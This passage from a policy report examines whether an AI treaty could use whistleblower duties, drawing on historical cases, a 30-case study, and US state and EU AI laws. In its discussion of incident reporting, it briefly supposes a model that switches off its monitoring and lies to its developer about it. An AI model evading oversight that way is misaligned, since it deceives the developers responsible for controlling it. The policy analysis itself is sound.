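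His job gave him excellent information, but his duty was to find leaks so that the institute could conceal them. He later said that he had found dangerous contamination, and that the institute's leaders cared more about secrecy than about the people exposed to it. His main objection was that the country was developing a new class of nerve agents, the Novichoks, while its diplomats were negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. No internal channel could have helped with that objection, because the people above him had approved the programme. In 1991 the state gave some of the programme's leaders a Lenin Prize for this work.

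Mirzayanov had no treaty body to tell either, because countries did not sign the Chemical Weapons Convention until January 1993. He published a first newspaper article in October 1991, and the institute dismissed him a few months later. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, published a fuller account in the weekly *Moscow News*. The security service arrested Mirzayanov in October, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. After a closed trial and protests from scientists abroad, the authorities dropped the case in March 1994, and he later moved to the United States.

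His timing may have been lucky. The Soviet Union had collapsed, newspapers had become much freer, and the new Russian government wanted good relations with the West. A chemist who had done the same in 1982 would probably not have found an editor to print the article or a court willing to release him.

His disclosure made the existence of the Novichoks public, but it did not lead to their inspection. Russia never declared them under the convention. The member states added them to the list of chemicals under the convention's strictest controls only in 2019, the year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. The parties to a treaty can therefore take a quarter of a century to act formally on a report from inside a secret programme, even when the report is accurate and public.

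### A director who ordered his staff to report

On 9 May 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), went further than any of these employers by ordering all employees to tell him about any activities, past or present, that might fall outside the agency's legal charter. They could contact his office directly, without going through their managers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the order as a precedent for leaders who want to show that compliance is a priority.

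The answers filled almost 700 pages, which people at the agency called the "family jewels". They described how the CIA had opened Americans' mail, followed journalists, collected information on opponents of the Vietnam War, held a Soviet defector in solitary confinement for years and plotted to assassinate foreign leaders. Many employees had long known of these activities. The mail opening had gone on for about 20 years, and the law that set the agency's charter dated from 1947.

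The law had not changed by 1973, but the CIA had a new director, Schlesinger, who came from outside the agency that February and had no part in the earlier operations. In May he learned that the CIA had helped a former officer, Howard Hunt, who then organised a burglary at a psychiatrist's office. Schlesinger was furious that nobody had told him, and he wanted to know what else might come out. His predecessor, Richard Helms, had been involved in several of the activities and, shortly before leaving, had ordered the destruction of the files on the agency's drug experiments. If Helms had ordered employees to report everything, they would have had to accuse him in reports that he would read.

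It's difficult to say how much the order contributed. The Watergate scandal had made exposure likely anyway, so employees had reason to give their own account early. Much of the file consists of memos from the heads of offices, whom Schlesinger had separately ordered to report. There seems to be no count of how many junior staff came forward, or of how many people knew something and still said nothing.

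The director also controlled who saw the reports. Schlesinger left within weeks to become defense secretary. His successor, William Colby, stopped or restricted some of the practices and told the heads of the congressional committees that oversaw the agency, but did not inform the public. Most of Congress learned of the domestic spying from a *New York Times* article in December 1974, more than a year and a half after the order, and the major investigations followed in 1975. The agency did not release the file until 2007, with parts removed.

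An order like Schlesinger's could help a new government or chief executive who inherits a covert AI programme and wants to end it. It could also help leaders who intend to obey the treaty but doubt that their agencies are obeying it. Leaders who are running the programme themselves will not give the order, or will give it for show and use the replies to find out who objects.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

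Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, collected the same 58 items of information about each of 30 whistleblower cases. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers, and one on Wikipedia. They spent between an hour and a half and three hours on each case, using interviews and news articles. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. Nearly three-quarters are American, and the most common industry is intelligence, with a fifth of the cases.

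Many results are ranges because the sources were sometimes incomplete. For example, 15 of the 30 people had a postgraduate degree and the education of another five was unknown, so the share is between 50% and 67%.

The typical whistleblower in the sample was a man in his mid-forties who worked for a very large organisation. At least 90% were insiders, and about four in five of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, though most of them could have had others. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had some prospect of financial gain. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to guard against flattering explanations, but motives are hard to establish from news articles, particularly when the main witness is the whistleblower.

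Half of the whistleblowers in the sample first reported inside the organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly. Only four are known to have sought anonymity. Two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who had both leaked classified American documents, later lost it.

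The 30 cases contradict Boisjoly's conclusion, drawn from research he had read, that all whistleblowers first try their chain of command. His other conclusion from that research, that organisations punish all who then go outside, looks too strong given the retaliation figures.

The study does not compare people whose jobs required them to report with people whose jobs did not. Some people in the sample clearly had safety or quality duties, including John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing, but Beri and Baker do not report separate results for them. On this subject, they say only that auditors may already have strong incentives to report, so a large reward might be excessive for them. The 30 cases could be coded by role, but each group would be so small that the comparison could detect only a very large difference.

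### Who is missing from the cases

Half of the people in Beri and Baker's sample reported outside their organization first, compared with about 4% of the reporters in Brown's 2008 survey. The two groups differ in country and in the kind of wrongdoing, but most of the gap could arise just because outside reports are more likely to become well known. Suppose 960 of 1,000 people report inside first and 40 report outside first. If one in 100 inside reports and one in four outside reports become well known, a list of well-known cases will contain about ten of each.

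Reprisals also attract attention to a case. A newspaper has little reason to write about an auditor whose board thanks her and fixes the problem, and such a case would not appear on either list. Moore, Boisjoly and the BART engineers became examples for textbooks and parliamentary inquiries partly because a bank failed, a shuttle exploded and a train overran a station. If the weather in Florida had been warmer that morning, Boisjoly's memos might still be in a company file, and few people would know whether Thiokol usually listened to its engineers. Famous cases therefore can't show how often an internal channel fails, or how likely a role reporter is to suffer for using it.

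People who kept quiet are even harder to study. Beri and Baker accept that their sample includes only people who managed to get a report through. They tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who did not report, but the information was too thin to publish. Boisjoly says that, apart from four engineers, none of his colleagues at the telephone meeting spoke for or against the launch, and that some people who had stayed silent later received promotions. The silent colleagues had seen the same evidence as the four engineers and belonged to the same profession. Comparing the two groups would reveal more about the effect of a duty than another account of Boisjoly's courage, but nobody seems to have recorded what the silent colleagues thought their duty was.

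## Reporting rules for AI safety staff and proposals for treaties

AI safety staff have no professional code like the one accountants have, and the main AI laws do not oblige them to report anything. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the company to tell a public authority about certain dangerous incidents. Some of these laws also give employees a right to report without reprisal.

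The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, largely follow the wording of California's law, which AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025). New York's first version differed more, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how an amendment brought it closer to California's.

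| Law | Company's duty to report incidents | Whom its whistleblower rules protect | Individual's duty to report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Within 15 days | Staff whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | Nobody; general labour law applies | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
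| Illinois, SB 315 | Within 72 hours | The same group as in California | None | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Without undue delay, for the most powerful models | People who learn of a breach through their work | None | Enforceable against model developers since August 2026 |

### Protection that depends on the job

SB 53's special protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This role-based definition includes a tester who checks whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, but probably excludes an engineer who maintains the training software and happens to see the tester's results. That engineer can still use California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of lawbreaking whether or not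 reporting is part of the employee's job.

Whereas the SEC's award rule mostly excludes people with oversight jobs, California gives them more than their colleagues get.

A covered employee may report to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority without telling a manager first. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes control.

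An employee who alleges retaliation must show that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can order the company to stop while the case continues, and in deciding whether to do so it must consider whether the reprisal would frighten other covered employees.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on the investigation. Developers must show these reports to their directors and officers each quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer, the company does not have to show it to that person, but the Act does not forbid it from doing so.

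The Act requires companies to notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities" under these rules, although the rules do not require them to report. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature an anonymised yearly summary of covered employees' reports. These summaries may become the first official record of how often AI safety staff use a channel built for them.

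### What testers find and what companies must report

All three states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model its developer can no longer control. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

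Designing such tests is a large part of safety staff's work. Suppose a tester builds an imitation of the company's network, and a model placed there switches off its monitoring and lies about it. The company has no incident to report. If the model did the same on the real network and the danger was great enough, the company would have to report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The exception is reasonable, because without it companies would have a motive to avoid difficult tests, but it means a worrying test result may reach the state only in a summary the company writes. Large developers must send these summaries, normally every three months, covering their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

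A tester who thinks the summary is misleading has a better claim to protection in California or Illinois, because a materially false statement about catastrophic risk violates the Act there.

Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model must report incidents, but only developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue face civil penalties for failing to do so. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A well-funded startup with no customers could therefore train a dangerous model and conceal an incident without risking these penalties.

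### New York's contacts and Illinois's auditors

New York's Act requires large developers to give the state the names of three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving officials' inquiries. Illinois has the same rule. But the company chooses these contacts, and the rule doesn't require them to volunteer information or to take reports from staff.

Illinois copies California's definition of a covered employee and adds its emergency management agency to the bodies an employee may contact. The Act leaves out California's rules on lawsuits and provides that it creates no private right to sue, so an employee who suffered a reprisal would have to rely on the state's Whistleblower Act. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from freedom of information requests, but the rules on employee reports are in Section 20, which seems to be a drafting slip. The slip may be worth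 correcting, because Danish air traffic controllers filed far fewer reports after the contents of reports became public.

The biggest addition in Illinois is a yearly audit of large developers by an outside firm, starting in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The auditors check whether the developer follows the Act's safety requirements, including the safety framework it must publish. They may see all the material they reasonably need, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report.

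These auditors will be role reporters with better access than most whistleblowers, but they report to the developer. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of their report, and to send the redacted copy to the state. Unlike Section 10A, the Illinois rules never require auditors to take a serious matter to the authorities themselves. The developer may also stop the auditors from taking notes or removing documents. The whistleblower rules cover only employees, so it's doubtful that they would protect an auditor who went to the Attorney General anyway.

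### The European reporting tool

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, examine models and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

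Individuals can report directly to the same office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It is open to anyone with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, including electricians at data centres as well as safety testers. People can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is, which should help them tell serious reports from vague ones. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office should say what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

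At first the tool offered confidentiality but no automatic protection against retaliation. Since 2 August 2026, reports of breaches of the AI Act have come under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which prohibits retaliation. AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers, explains that a whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it, even if it turns out to be wrong.

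European reporting rules therefore protect a wider group than California's do. They place no extra duties on safety staff, and an employee who sees a breach and says nothing does not violate them.

### What developers ask of their own staff

An employer can go further than these laws by making reporting part of a job. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety framework, required one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to notify the board promptly of any breach of the policy that posed a material risk of catastrophic harm. Other employees could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and the company promised a way to reach the board if the report concerned the officer. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

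OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in the same month. Earlier that year it had faced criticism over exit agreements under which former employees could lose their shares if they spoke badly of the company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also cites reporting that some leading AI companies suppressed whistleblowers. Public debate has mostly been about whether companies would let their staff speak, and much less about whether companies should require them to.

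A company policy binds the employee through the employment contract, and the company can usually change it. American state law now makes parts of such policies harder to ignore, because a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to comply with its own published framework. If a framework required the head of testing to report certain results to the board and the company prevented the report, the Attorney General could sue the company. The head of testing would still have no legal duty to the state. The company could also remove the requirement, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

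### Why these laws would miss much of a covert programme

Nobody wrote these laws to enforce a treaty, and they leave several gaps that would matter for one.

The first gap is that these laws exclude some government and military programmes. The New York and Illinois Acts apply to individuals and "nongovernmental" organisations, so they do not cover government laboratories. California excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. Its Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might remove protection that a safety engineer was relying on. The EU's AI Act likewise does not cover AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

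The listed recipients are also unsuitable for a treaty. California's list covers state and federal authorities and people inside the company, and Illinois adds one state agency. An engineer who reported even a serious violation to an international body would fall outside both states' special rules.

The treaty draft discussed below also has a lower computing threshold than the American laws. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, while the laws apply only to developers that have gone above 10²⁶ or have started to. A company that trained its largest model with 5 × 10²⁴ calculations would have used five times the treaty limit but only a twentieth of the SB 53 threshold, so its safety staff would not be covered employees under that law.

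### Treaty drafts that protect and reward

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has written a complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban the largest training runs, approve and monitor smaller ones, register AI chips and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. No government has adopted the draft, and its drafters accept that the political will does not yet exist.

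Article X of the draft protects and rewards "Covered Whistleblowers". These are inducements, so an engineer who kept quiet would lose a possible payment but break no rule. The draft's obligations fall mainly on states, which must prohibit and prevent the restricted research. A state could pass a law requiring its own safety staff to report, but it would not want to enforce that law if it were running a covert programme.

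In a later paper on checking compliance with the research limits, Scher places whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects. One reason is that good research can require very little equipment. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight top-end chips provide. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored sites. A small team could make progress within that limit, and inspectors who looked only for large data centres would miss it, but members of the team would know about the work and could report it.

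Scher suggests secure and anonymous channels, rewards modelled on the SEC's, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The SEC offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty would need a different formula, because a state caught running a covert programme may never pay a fine that the treaty body could use to fund a reward.

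World leaders would also declare that taking part in banned research is a serious offence, even under orders. This would give engineers a reason to refuse the work, but not a duty to report it. It could even discourage reporting, because safety staff who had already tested a banned model might fear that reporting it would lead to their own conviction, unless the treaty promised them immunity.

How many people a reporting duty would bind depends on whom the drafters include. Scher and colleagues count thousands of relevant researchers if they include only technical staff at the leading companies, and tens of millions if they include every software engineer and chip company employee. They consider tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. If a duty covered 30,000 people and one in a hundred sent a precautionary report each year, the treaty body would receive 300 reports a year even if no one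 broke the treaty.

That number could fall quickly. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. A covert programme would then need chips and electricity but few researchers, so fewer people could expose it and a duty to report would be less useful.

### Which staff would know about a violation

Baker and colleagues examine six separate ways of verifying an AI agreement. Three use technical devices and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and ready to use, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

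They divide verification into four checks. The table lists each check with the people who would be best placed to notice a breach, inferred from what their jobs involve.

| What inspectors need to establish | Who would probably know of a breach | Would safety staff know? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers produced their declared models and outputs as they say they did | Engineers who ran the training | Sometimes, if a model is more capable than its stated history suggests |
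| Test results for declared models are accurate | Safety testers | Usually |
| Known data centres did no undeclared work | Staff who schedule jobs and maintain the chips | Rarely |
| Nobody has a hidden data centre | Builders, electricians, chip buyers and the programme's leaders | Only if they work with its models |

A duty that covered only safety staff would work well for the second check but badly for the fourth. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. The leaders of a covert programme could also do without safety staff, or give the title to people they trusted, but they could hardly do without electricians. Treaty drafters who want reports about hidden sites may therefore need to extend the duty to people with jobs outside AI safety. Most of them would be non-role reporters under a legal duty, and in the Australian survey ordinary employees with such a duty fared no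 better than those who reported without one.

### Auditors who work for the treaty body

Scher also proposes that the treaty body station its own full-time auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, such as the leading AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They see the plant's daily work, but its managers do not employ them and cannot dismiss them.

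An auditor employed by the treaty body would have a reporting role without depending on the suspect for a salary, and would not need an internal reporting channel. Of the arrangements in these proposals, this one comes closest to making it somebody's job to report violations.

Resident auditing can work only where the treaty body knows that the organisation exists. Auditors might catch a secret team inside a declared company if they could go wherever they liked. They would not detect a laboratory at an undeclared military base, although a sudden departure of researchers from a declared company might give them a clue.

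Inspectors could also reach employees through interviews. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to interview staff at the sites they visit, and Scher suggests doing the same with AI researchers. An employee who would never write to a treaty body might answer a direct question, as Boisjoly did after the Challenger disaster. But Scher adds that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by inspectors. If that country was responsible for the covert programme, the researcher would have to answer in front of its representative.

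### Statements that several employees sign

Under another of Scher's proposals, an organisation would regularly submit a statement, signed by five or more employees from different divisions, that it is neither doing nor planning restricted research. The proposal is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the chief executive and finance director of a listed company to certify its financial reports, with criminal penalties for false certification.

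An engineer who knows about a violation can normally keep quiet by doing nothing, but one who is required to sign a statement about violations has to lie in writing, refuse to sign, or tell somebody. If the treaty body learned of a refusal, that would itself be informative. The requirement is also narrower than a general duty to report, and breaches are easier to prove because the signed statement records what the person claimed to know and when.

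Scher considers the method cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Such an adversary could undermine it by choosing who signs. Suppose 20 people in an organisation of 1,000 know about a secret project. The leaders could pick five signatories who know nothing and will sign honestly, or five accomplices who will lie.

The method looks stronger if the treaty body picks the names. Five people drawn at random would include at least one of the 20 about 10% of the time. If the body drew again every quarter, the chance of asking at least one of the 20 within three years would be about 70%. The chance of discovery is lower, because some of those asked would lie. These figures also assume that the 20 are on the list of employees, but the leaders of a covert programme could move them to an organisation that the treaty body had never heard of.

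Scher's proposal to teach researchers the rules and how to report violations would support these statements, because people can't honestly certify that there is no restricted research if they don't know what the treaty restricts.

### A duty to report in a model nuclear treaty

An older draft treaty, the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, does require individuals to report violations to the agency that would enforce it. This responsibility takes precedence over secrecy obligations in national security laws and employment contracts. Lawyers, scientists and doctors who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons wrote the draft in 1997 and revised it in 2007, when Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted it to the United Nations.

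The draft both requires reporting and protects those who report. The agency would keep reports confidential until someone brought formal charges, except where its investigation required disclosure. States could not arrest or prosecute people for giving the agency information in good faith, and employers could not discriminate against them.

The clause on secrecy addresses the flaw that makes the accountants' code ineffective, its ban on disclosures that break the law. If Russian law had contained a similar clause when Vil Mirzayanov wrote about the Novichok programme, and he had taken his information to a treaty agency, prosecutors would have had no lawful basis for charging him with revealing secrets. They might have charged him anyway, because even if a treaty requires a state's courts to disregard its secrecy laws, the state still appoints the judges and runs the prisons.

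The duty applies to everyone, from weapons designers to cleaners. It would not make reporting part of anybody's job, and most people would have no particular reason to think the clause was meant for them.

The model convention binds no state. In 2017, states adopted a nuclear ban treaty that requires governments to prevent and punish prohibited activities by people under their control, but it does not require those people to report anything. Even governments willing to give up nuclear weapons altogether left out a reporting duty, which suggests that it would be difficult to include one in an AI treaty.

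### The designated person in shipping

International shipping has a binding rule that creates a reporting post. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains had earlier asked the company for bridge lights showing whether the doors were closed, but managers ashore had dismissed the idea.

The International Safety Management Code, which governments adopted in 1993 and began to make compulsory in 1998, is meant to keep safety warnings from stopping at middle management. Every shipping company must designate a person ashore who has direct access to the highest level of management. This person monitors the safety of each ship and makes sure it gets enough resources and onshore support. The company must also have procedures for the crew to report accidents and hazards. The country where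 the ship is registered, or an organisation acting for it, checks these arrangements and issues the certificates that the company and ship need to operate.

The code requires the company to create the post, so the system does not depend on one officer's courage. A captain knows whom to call, and directors would find it harder to claim they had not been told about a danger. New York's contact person for AI developers has a much weaker position, with no guaranteed access to the board and no responsibility for hearing from staff.

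In shipping, the designated person reports to the top of the company, which usually has good reasons to keep its ships afloat. This reporting line is a problem in the case of a covert AI programme, because the company's leaders may be involved. An AI treaty that borrowed the post would have to add a second reporting line from the designated person to the treaty body, and prevent the company from replacing anyone who used it.

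## Would a treaty duty raise reporting where no internal channel exists?

The effect of a treaty duty depends mainly on who is hiding the programme. If a company is hiding it from its own government, the government can enforce the duty and protect the people who obey it. If the government is hiding it from the treaty body, the duty can work only through the engineer's own sense of obligation and whatever help other countries can offer.

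In the late 1950s Seymour Melman, an industrial engineering professor, and Lewis Bohn, an arms control researcher, separately proposed "inspection by the people", in which citizens would report their own governments' breaches of disarmament treaties to an international authority. According to Bansak (2012), Melman reasoned that any major evasion would need many people. Bohn wanted the treaty to require governments to pass laws making it a crime to keep quiet about a violation.

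### The case for a duty

A duty to report settles who should speak. It also addresses a tester's worry that reporting a forbidden training run would be treason. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) gives the fullest version of this argument. Rotblat, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb and later campaigned to abolish it, wanted every country that joined a nuclear disarmament treaty to write the right and duty to report into its own law. The law would then require people to tell an international body about a secret weapon, and Rotblat expected this to remove the stigma of spying on colleagues.

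A duty also gives an engineer a defence in court. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, argued at his trial that he had acted to make Israel acknowledge the programme and open it to inspection. He served 18 years in prison. Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017), in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, cite his case in calling for a "Rotblat clause", with national laws that oblige all citizens to report and that protect those who do. Under such a clause, Vanunu could have cited a legal duty in his defence instead of relying only on his own judgement of what was right.

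The same argument could help an engineer who flees. Refugee law generally does not protect people from punishment for an ordinary crime, and most countries treat revealing state secrets as one. An engineer facing prison for obeying a treaty that the government had signed would have a stronger claim to asylum. An asylum clause in the treaty would remove most of the uncertainty. The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which the United Nations circulated, gives people who report a violation a right to asylum in every other member state if they are in danger where they live.

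Staff can cite a reporting duty to refuse a request without ever making a report. Suppose a manager asks a tester to examine an unregistered model and keep no record. The tester can reply that the law would require a report. This is easier than making an accusation, and it comes before anyone has done anything wrong. The manager then has to drop the request or find another tester. A few such refusals could slow a programme even if nobody contacted the treaty body. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, expected that publicly urging citizens to report violations would also confuse a government's own staff about its real policy and hurt their morale.

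### The case against a duty

A government that runs a covert programme wants its staff to stay silent, even though it is supposed to punish them for not reporting. Its prosecutors will not charge an engineer for failing to report, and may well charge one who does. Portnoy doubted for this reason that Bohn's criminal penalty would work. He expected people who faced contradictory government policies to do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation. Leaders of a covert AI programme could easily provide that justification by telling staff that a rival country was already cheating.

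The engineer's position would offer little protection either. Auditors have some standing because boards, regulators and their profession all accept that they report things. But the people running a covert programme would decide who held its safety jobs and could abolish those jobs at any time. Brown found that even in ordinary workplaces, the role itself made almost no difference to how management treated people.

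A duty that named particular jobs would also give the security service a list of people to watch.

A reporting duty also creates a problem for people who hesitate. A tester who discovers a violation in January and reports it in June also admits to breaching the duty for five months, and waiting longer makes the admission worse. The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention would partly remedy this by letting its agency exempt people from punishment if they admit their own violation before the agency hears of it from someone else. That could even encourage participants in a violation to compete to confess first. The exemption would matter to a fair number of people, because Beri and Baker judged that between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers they studied had been complicit in the wrongdoing.

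### When the duty conflicts with secrecy law

A treaty mainly creates obligations for states, while national law usually determines which crimes an engineer can be charged with and which defences are available. If a government accepts a reporting duty but leaves its secrecy law unchanged, its judges may apply the secrecy law. Treaties and drafts deal with this conflict in very different ways.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material does not require states to provide information that their own law forbids them to communicate or that would endanger their security (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). This clause concerns what states must disclose. If an AI treaty applied the same principle to individuals, a government could cancel their duty to report by classifying the programme.

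The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, by contrast, places the duty above national security law. In case courts ignore this, anyone who suffers an adverse national decision because of information they gave the agency may appeal to the agency, whose ruling is final. An engineer convicted of revealing secrets could therefore ask an international body to overrule the court. But the engineer would probably be in prison while waiting for the ruling, and a government that had already broken the treaty's main promise might ignore the ruling too.

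The AI treaty draft by Scher and colleagues lies between the two. It voids non-disclosure agreements where they would limit a protected report, and it includes criminal proceedings and imprisonment among the reprisals that states must prevent. It has no express provision overriding secrecy statutes, so a prosecutor could argue that a trial for revealing state secrets is not a reprisal. But the draft treats mistreating a whistleblower as a violation in itself, which matters because an arrest may be easier to prove than a hidden data centre. Portnoy similarly thought that, in arms control, evidence of a government suppressing reports should count as evidence of a breach.

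Rotblat's proposal has an advantage even if nobody reports anything. If each country had to amend its secrecy law before the treaty took effect, the other parties could read the amendment and would notice if a government later repealed it. Rotblat thought such laws might be easier to pass than people feared, since each would only support an agreement the government had already made. But when supporters proposed a Rotblat clause during the talks on the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, the states did not agree to it, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023).

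Changing the law would remove only the formal threat. Portnoy doubted that anything could protect people from unofficial repression or from being shunned by those around them.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose *n* people know about a covert programme, and each has the same probability *p* of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody reports is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses invented values to show how a duty could help and how the state's response could cancel the benefit.

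| Situation | Who knows, and how likely each is to report | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | 20 people at 1% | 18% |
| Duty, with the same staff | 20 people at 3% | 46% |
| Duty, and the state cuts the informed group to five | 5 people at 3% | 14% |
| Duty, and 15 people without the duty replace 15 who had it | 5 people at 3% and 15 at 1% | 26% |
| Duty, and people without it replace everyone who had it | 20 people at 1% | 18% |

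The duty lowers the chance of a report only if the programme can run with far fewer informed people. If each person under the duty has a 3% chance of reporting, seven people give a 19% chance of at least one report, slightly higher than the chance with 20 people and no duty. Six people give 17%. If the state has to replace the people it excludes, the duty doesn't lower the chance of a report in this example, but it may not raise it either.

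The formula greatly overestimates the chance that someone in a large programme will report. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, excluding Microsoft staff. If each had a 1% chance of reporting, the formula gives a 94% chance that at least one would, and a duty would hardly be necessary. Yet the CIA opened private mail for about 20 years even though many of its employees knew about it.

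People in the same programme do not decide independently. They have the same leaders, have passed the same loyalty checks and live under the same surveillance, so whatever silences one of them probably silences the rest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that conditions allow anybody to report safely, and nobody reports otherwise. If conditions allow it, each of 20 people has a 10% chance of reporting without a duty and a 30% chance with one. Each person's overall chance of reporting is then 1% without the duty and 3% with it. The duty raises the chance of at least one report only from 8.8% to 10%, whereas it would raise it from 18% to 46% if people with the same overall chances decided independently.

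In this version, doubling the chance of safe conditions would raise the chance of a report to nearly 18% without any duty, a far larger effect than the duty would have. If fear is what everyone has in common, a safe way to report would increase reporting more than a stronger obligation would.

The formula also leaves out the benefit of naming one person, which could stop people from waiting for each other.

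### Keeping duty-holders out

The danger in the table's third row is realistic because the leaders of a covert programme choose who joins it. If the duty covers "safety staff", they can ask an ordinary engineer to do the testing. Companies already do something similar when they direct auditors away from high-risk areas. Excluding safety staff could leave the programme without experienced testers, so dangerous behaviour in its models might go unnoticed. The risk would fall partly on people outside the programme, and a treaty that made secret AI work less safe would have failed in an important way.

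Drafters could attach the duty to what a person knows instead of their job title. A duty on anyone who learns of a forbidden training run would cover an engineer who takes over the testing, whatever their title. The disadvantage is that people outside oversight jobs would lack the training and routine that come with those jobs.

A treaty could also place the duty on people with scarce skills. A government that wanted to defeat monitoring devices built into AI chips would probably need specialists in hardware security. Baker and colleagues interviewed an academic who estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students. A treaty body could plausibly get to know most of a group that small, and a violator would find it hard to proceed without help from any of them.

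Secrecy within the programme also puts some people beyond the reach of a reporting duty, because they contribute to a violation without knowing it. An engineer may prepare data for a model and never learn how large the training run will be, and so have no violation to report. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work. The engineer might then notice that the employer declared half as much training data as the team had prepared.

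Baker and colleagues raise the idea of requiring AI systems that replace engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Leaders could have this behaviour removed, but they would need people to do it, and those people could report the removal.

### What has to go right before a report is useful

For a treaty duty to raise reporting, the engineer first has to feel bound by it. The survey of audit directors and the laboratory experiment with a command both suggest that feeling bound matters, but neither tested a duty that contradicted the orders of the reporter's own state.

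Opinion polls are a weak guide to how many people would report a violation. A 1958 poll in six countries asked people whether they would report someone who was secretly making forbidden weapons. Rotblat notes that at least half of the respondents in each country said they would, including 84% of scientists and engineers compared with 69% of others. However, Portnoy points out that the question referred to "someone" in the country, so it is unclear how many people imagined reporting their own government. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and Brown found that such predictions were a poor guide to how often people report outside their organisation.

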